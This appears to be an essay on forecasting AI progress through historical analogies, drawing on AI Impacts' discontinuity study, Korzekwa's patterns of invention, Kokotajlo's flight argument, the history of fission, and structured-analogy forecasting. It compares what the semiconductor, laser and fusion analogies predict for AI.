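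METR tentatively concluded that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explained most of the company's recent acceleration. This is the most direct evidence from 2026, and it suggests that AI can already speed up AI research. For the process to reinforce itself, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improve, which this evidence does not show.

Faster research would not necessarily bring better understanding. AI systems could try thousands of changes and keep those that work, as the speedrun volunteers did, without explaining any of them. They might make faster progress on theories like Cagnetta's, whose numerical predictions a computer can check against experiments, than on interpretability, where people still have to judge whether an explanation makes sense.

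Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect human experts to remain involved. They give no measurements to support this judgment. They also argue that people will need a theory they can follow in order to supervise AI systems. An AI might find equations that accurately predict a model's abilities but that no person can interpret. Developers could use those equations to design better models, and progress could become faster and more predictable without anyone knowing why the models worked.

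## Arguments from past breakthroughs to AI

Forecasters who distrust trend lines often compare AI with an earlier breakthrough. They may cite the atomic bomb if they expect a sudden leap, or fusion if they expect a long disappointment. The choice of comparison can determine their forecast before they have looked at AI itself.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

While studying major inventions for AI Impacts, Korzekwa noticed four patterns. The first is that a new device is usually almost useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Inventors who are struggling to make something work at all tend to ignore whatever would make it practical.

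The second pattern is that progress speeds up after a breakthrough. One measure of telecommunications, the rate of data multiplied by the distance it travels, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after. A first version leaves many easy improvements to make, and people learn faster once they have something to use. Korzekwa considers this pattern less reliable than the first because of exceptions such as computer hardware.

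Third, progress often accelerates before the famous invention too. Steamships cut Atlantic crossing times by a factor of four in roughly the same century that the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the ocean. Korzekwa admits that this may simply be because progress in most technologies was speeding up between 1700 and 1950.

The fourth pattern, and the most relevant to understanding, is that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until somebody demonstrated one. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and the dispute eventually led to the cable's failure. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first atomic bomb not to explode.

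Korzekwa distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from confusion about the basic problem. Researchers disagreed about whether penicillin was stable enough to make a useful drug, but they agreed that the mould produced something that stopped bacteria growing. Deep learning may be less well understood than penicillin was, because theorists have not agreed on why its main methods work. But the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a good theory of lift, so the lack of a theory does not rule out a breakthrough.

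If AI follows the four patterns, the first system with an important new ability will probably perform badly and then improve very quickly. Korzekwa allows for an exception if a government spends billions on the first version. He also thinks experts will keep arguing about whether something is feasible until somebody does it.

He offers all this as claims to check, drawn from a sample that favoured sudden progress. He puts a 50% chance on at least one of the four patterns being mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally likely to hold, that would mean about 84% confidence in each (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

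Another weakness of the fourth pattern is that experts also disagree about ideas that never work. Their disagreement about whether language models can match people at everything is therefore poor evidence of whether success is near or far away.

### How often progress jumps

Korzekwa's examples came from a larger project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. The project aimed to find out how often technological progress jumps suddenly, to give forecasters a starting estimate for AI.

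AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly departed from it.

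It examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
- the steamship Great Eastern;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
- the George Washington Bridge;
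- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War;
- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental missile;
- a high-temperature superconductor.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper limit for technology in general, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Each trend averaged about one such jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14% of total progress.

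Better understanding had little to do with most of the ten breakthroughs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that the Great Eastern existed mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a gigantic ship would be a good idea. The ship ran at a loss for years. The George Washington Bridge, however, did use a new theory of bridge design. The superconductor went against accepted theory. Physicists took their 1957 explanation of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin.

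Forecasters could have predicted some of the jumps by watching the right trend. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic must travel at about 7,000 knots, or it will fall short. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so a forecaster could have seen that weapons would suddenly cross the ocean much faster once rockets had the range. The jump could not be predicted from the record of crossing speeds, because that record included only vehicles that could already make the trip.

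Jumps often coincided with changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The growth rate can also change without a jump, as it did in telecommunications when optical fibre arrived.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out on the graph.

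These two results are less reassuring than they seem, because even a large jump equals few years of progress in a fast-moving field. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. Explosives had improved so slowly that AI Impacts equates this jump, about eleven doublings, to some 7,000 years of progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a 2,250-fold increase in it would equal less than four years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate jump.

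### Birds, aeroplanes and brains

People who expect human-level AI to take a long time often point out how much about the brain nobody can explain. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that this is almost no evidence either way. His argument has five steps:

1. In some design problems, more of one input makes up for a poor design. With a strong enough engine, an aircraft can fly with an inefficient wing.
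2. For flight, that input was engine power for a given weight. People built aeroplanes soon after engines matched the muscles of birds.
3. Evolution makes its products intricate and efficient even where something crude would do. A bird's wing would look just as mysterious whether or not a simple machine could fly.
4. For AI, the equivalent inputs are the size of the network and the length of its training, and developers can buy both with computing power.
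5. Once developers can train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human life, human-level AI should therefore be possible in principle, and the remaining details should take only a few years.

The third step can be put in terms of probability. New evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how likely each made it:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AI is easy) ÷ P(evidence if AI is hard)

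If the brain would almost certainly look mysterious in either case, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds barely change. To argue for delay from a feature of the brain, someone must show both that AI needs that feature and that researchers will not find a substitute soon after they have enough computing power.

People once made a similar objection to flight. Birds could soar for long distances without flapping, and nobody had worked out how, but the first aeroplanes didn't need to soar. Likewise, AI may not need to learn from as few examples as people do. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and such models became useful anyway.

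Kokotajlo guessed that engine power was decisive before he looked at the data. He then found that the Wrights' engine was close to bird muscle, and an assistant's graph of engines over time also fit his guess. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the graph makes it look. Samuel Langley's engine was about four times as powerful as the Wrights', but his aircraft still fell into the river, so power was not enough in 1903. A stronger engine can also lift a badly designed aircraft without making it controllable. Kokotajlo's own example of how extra power simplifies design has this problem. He imagined a craft with rotors that a low centre of gravity would keep steady, then acknowledged that it would not.

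Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for his fifth step because it is a single case. The argument is stronger as a reply to people who appeal to the brain's mysteries. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, while neuroscientists still cannot explain most of how people think.

### Whether AI is more like fusion

One reader replied to Kokotajlo with the example of fusion. An optimist in the 1950s could have said that temperature and pressure were the main inputs, that the sun proved fusion was possible, and that controlling the plasma was a detail. Physicists have since made plasmas hotter than the centre of the sun, but nobody has built a fusion power station because, on this view, controlling the plasma was the main obstacle.

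Kokotajlo replied that the important question is whether more of the main input makes the remaining problems easier. He thought that extra engine power did this for flight, and guessed that extra heat and pressure did not do it for fusion. He gave two reasons to think that extra computing power would do it for AI. A larger network with longer training can make up for an inefficient way of learning. Developers can also use computing power to search for better designs, because an AI system runs on a computer, where they can test many of its abilities. He did not consider this reply decisive.

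Another participant disputed the comparison from the opposite direction, arguing that control would be a secondary difficulty in fusion and that stronger magnets would solve much of it. If so, fusion also depends on a main input, which engineers do not yet have enough of. The same person suggested tiny self-copying robots as a better counterexample, since even with a machine that could put every atom exactly where an engineer wanted, the engineer would still have to work out what to build.

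The evidence on scaling partly supports Kokotajlo. Language models' average error falls predictably as developers add computing power, whereas fusion researchers never saw such predictable improvement from heating a plasma. But lower average error does not guarantee that a model will gain every ability, and searching for designs works only where developers can quickly test which design is better. The comparison with flight is therefore most convincing for programming and mathematics, and least convincing for work that takes months to judge.

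### Fission from 1933 to 1945

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a technology that arrived suddenly. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that nobody could control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Discovery of Fission*, he added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". He had reason to doubt it, since every nuclear experiment of the 1930s used far more energy than it released.

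On 12 September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the talk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he then thought of a way to release the energy. If a nucleus gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. He patented the idea in 1934 but did not know which element would work and could not get money to test the candidates.

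Meanwhile, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi was firing neutrons at uranium. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Early Atomic Science* explains that researchers thought the products were new elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products as either radium or barium. Barium has a little over half the mass of uranium, and physicists thought that a single neutron could not break off so much. Hahn later recalled that he and Strassmann had not dared to think it was barium.

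Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had the explanation. A nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid, so a neutron can set it wobbling until it splits in two. Frisch needed about two days to build the equipment that confirmed it.

Progress after that was extraordinarily fast. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* gives the sequence:

- In March 1939 three teams found that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.
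- In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 5 kg of pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could make a bomb. The figure was much too low, but it made a bomb seem practical.
- In March 1940 Fermi and Szilard received $6,000 to test graphite as a material for slowing neutrons.
- In early 1941 chemists at Berkeley isolated plutonium, a second possible fuel.

Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery. The American project had cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

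Fission is strong evidence for the weak form of the claim about understanding, because researchers who knew how nuclei split could work out which materials they needed before they had made them. But the discovery of fission was itself "totally unanticipated", according to the American Institute of Physics, and no one could have predicted it from a graph of earlier explosives.

### What made the bomb unusual

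People who compare AI with the atomic bomb may mean either of two things. The first is the chain reaction in a pile of uranium. If each split nucleus causes an average of 0.99 more to split, the reaction dies away, and only about 0.004% of it is left after 1,000 rounds. If the average is 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in as many rounds. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this as an analogy for AI that improves itself. Forethought's calculation has an equivalent threshold at r = 1, above which each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last.

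Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against inferring the leap in the power of weapons from the nuclear chain reaction. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so a chain reaction alone cannot explain why nuclear weapons were so much stronger.

A better explanation is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) noted that a kilogram of nuclear fuel typically holds about a hundred thousand times as much energy as a kilogram of chemical fuel, with almost nothing in between. She also argued that a weak first bomb was impossible because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fuel. The writer Gwern Branwen objected in a comment that the United States later built a nuclear weapon equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that such a weapon could still be far stronger for its weight than a chemical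 one.

The circumstances were also unusual. Physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history, when a government would pay almost anything for a new weapon. Korzekwa points out that usable uranium and plutonium were so scarce that engineers had a strong reason to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. That is why the bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern he describes, in which the first version of a technology performs poorly.

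Modern AI has had many weak versions, and developers have sold a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Byrnes in effect proposes one, since he expects a brain-like method to need far less computing power than today's methods. AI would be much more like fission if he is right, but the history of fission isn't evidence that he is.

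The size of the leap also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost roughly $10,400 a ton. So nuclear weapons brought thousands of years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but perhaps none in explosive power per dollar. The estimate is rough, partly because it counts the cost of the whole nuclear weapon but only the explosive material in a conventional one.

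### Choosing the comparison

One critic of Korzekwa's essay argued that the exercise is worthless because anyone can choose the technology, period and measure that support the conclusion they already hold. Someone could cite the Wright brothers to show that experts are too cautious, or flying cars to show the opposite. The critic recommended looking at physics instead. Scientists could measure the energy stored in nuclei early in the twentieth century, and it was a better guide to how powerful a bomb could be than any trend in explosives.

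AI Impacts' own data support part of this complaint. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time compared with a trend in which ships grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating percentage rate, and compared with that trend, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead.

Forecasters who reject all comparisons with past breakthroughs have only intuition to guide their first guess at how likely a sudden leap in AI is. Physics can help with energy or speed, where scientists know what sets the limits, but nobody has an equivalent formula for how much intelligence a given computer could support. AI Impacts therefore uses the frequency of past jumps as a starting point, which forecasters can adjust as they learn more about AI.

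A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses in this way. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about how much a reference class can help. Kahneman's team was designing a school course and expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked a member with long experience how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

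That example works well because many similar projects had clear outcomes. AI could belong with inventions that imitate something in nature, with software, or with technologies that attract enormous investment. Each class gives a different answer, and most contain only a few good cases.

### An experiment on using analogies

Green and Armstrong tested whether a fixed procedure makes analogies more reliable. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply predicted the outcome. Others listed similar cases, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case's result to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong used the outcome matched to each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

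| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, one case recalled | 38% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases recalled | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts did worse when they ignored their own analogies. In 22 instances, an expert's final prediction contradicted the cases the expert had listed, and only 25% of those predictions were correct. Applying the rule to the same experts' cases gave correct predictions 45% of the time. Neither discussing the problem with colleagues nor long experience of managing conflicts improved the predictions.

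The evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only eight conflicts, and the 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random, so experts who could recall several cases may have been better forecasters for other reasons. The method would be harder to apply to AI, because hardly anyone has worked on several technological revolutions, whereas people can live through several pay disputes.

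The procedure can also go wrong at the first step, describing the problem. Green and Armstrong later used it on what they called the "global warming alarm movement". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Asking people for cases similar to an alarm is likely to remind them of false alarms. Asking for cases similar to "the AI bubble" would likewise produce a different list from asking about "the AI revolution".

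### One question, three analogies

To see how much the choice matters, suppose METR's 50% time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, and we want to forecast the horizon for November 2029.

If AI follows the pattern of semiconductors, the horizon will keep doubling at a constant pace. Ten doublings in three years would increase it 1,024-fold to about 41,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Chip makers sustained their trend by hiring ever more researchers, so this forecast depends on AI developers also being able to keep increasing their effort. If training compute had to keep growing four- or fivefold a year, it would have to be 64 to 125 times as large by 2029.

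If AI follows the same path as fusion, progress stops, as it did for the triple product after 1995, and the forecast for AI is still 40 hours. This assumes that the next improvement will cost more than companies are willing to pay or take them many years to build.

Laser progress was fast at first, then slowed. Korzekwa estimates that light intensity doubled about every six months for the first fifteen years. If the average doubling time over the laser's first five decades was one year, later doublings took about 21 months each, or 3.5 times as long. Applying this pattern to AI depends on when AI's equivalent of the first laser appeared. A fifteen-year fast period would end in late 2027 if that equivalent was AlexNet in 2012, or in 2032 if it was the transformer in 2017.

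| Analogy | Deciding assumption | Horizon in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Effort keeps rising enough to hold the pace | 41,000 hours |
| Laser, counted from 2017 | The fast period has years left | 41,000 hours |
| Laser, counted from 2012 | The fast period ends in late 2027 | 1,500 hours |
| Fusion | The next step is too expensive or slow | 40 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,000. Changing only the starting date in the laser analogy changes its forecast about 27-fold. Someone who thinks AI's equivalent of the first laser is still to come would make a fifth forecast, in which progress is faster than it is today.

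None of the four deciding assumptions is about how well people understand the technology. Physicists had an excellent theory of lasers both when progress was fast and when it was slow. A forecaster would learn more by checking the assumptions directly, for example whether spending on computing keeps growing and whether each improvement costs much more than the one before. In late 2026 spending was still rising, which favours the semiconductor forecast over the fusion one for the next year or so. It is much weaker evidence about 2029, because the growth in computing that the forecast may require becomes harder to pay for each year.
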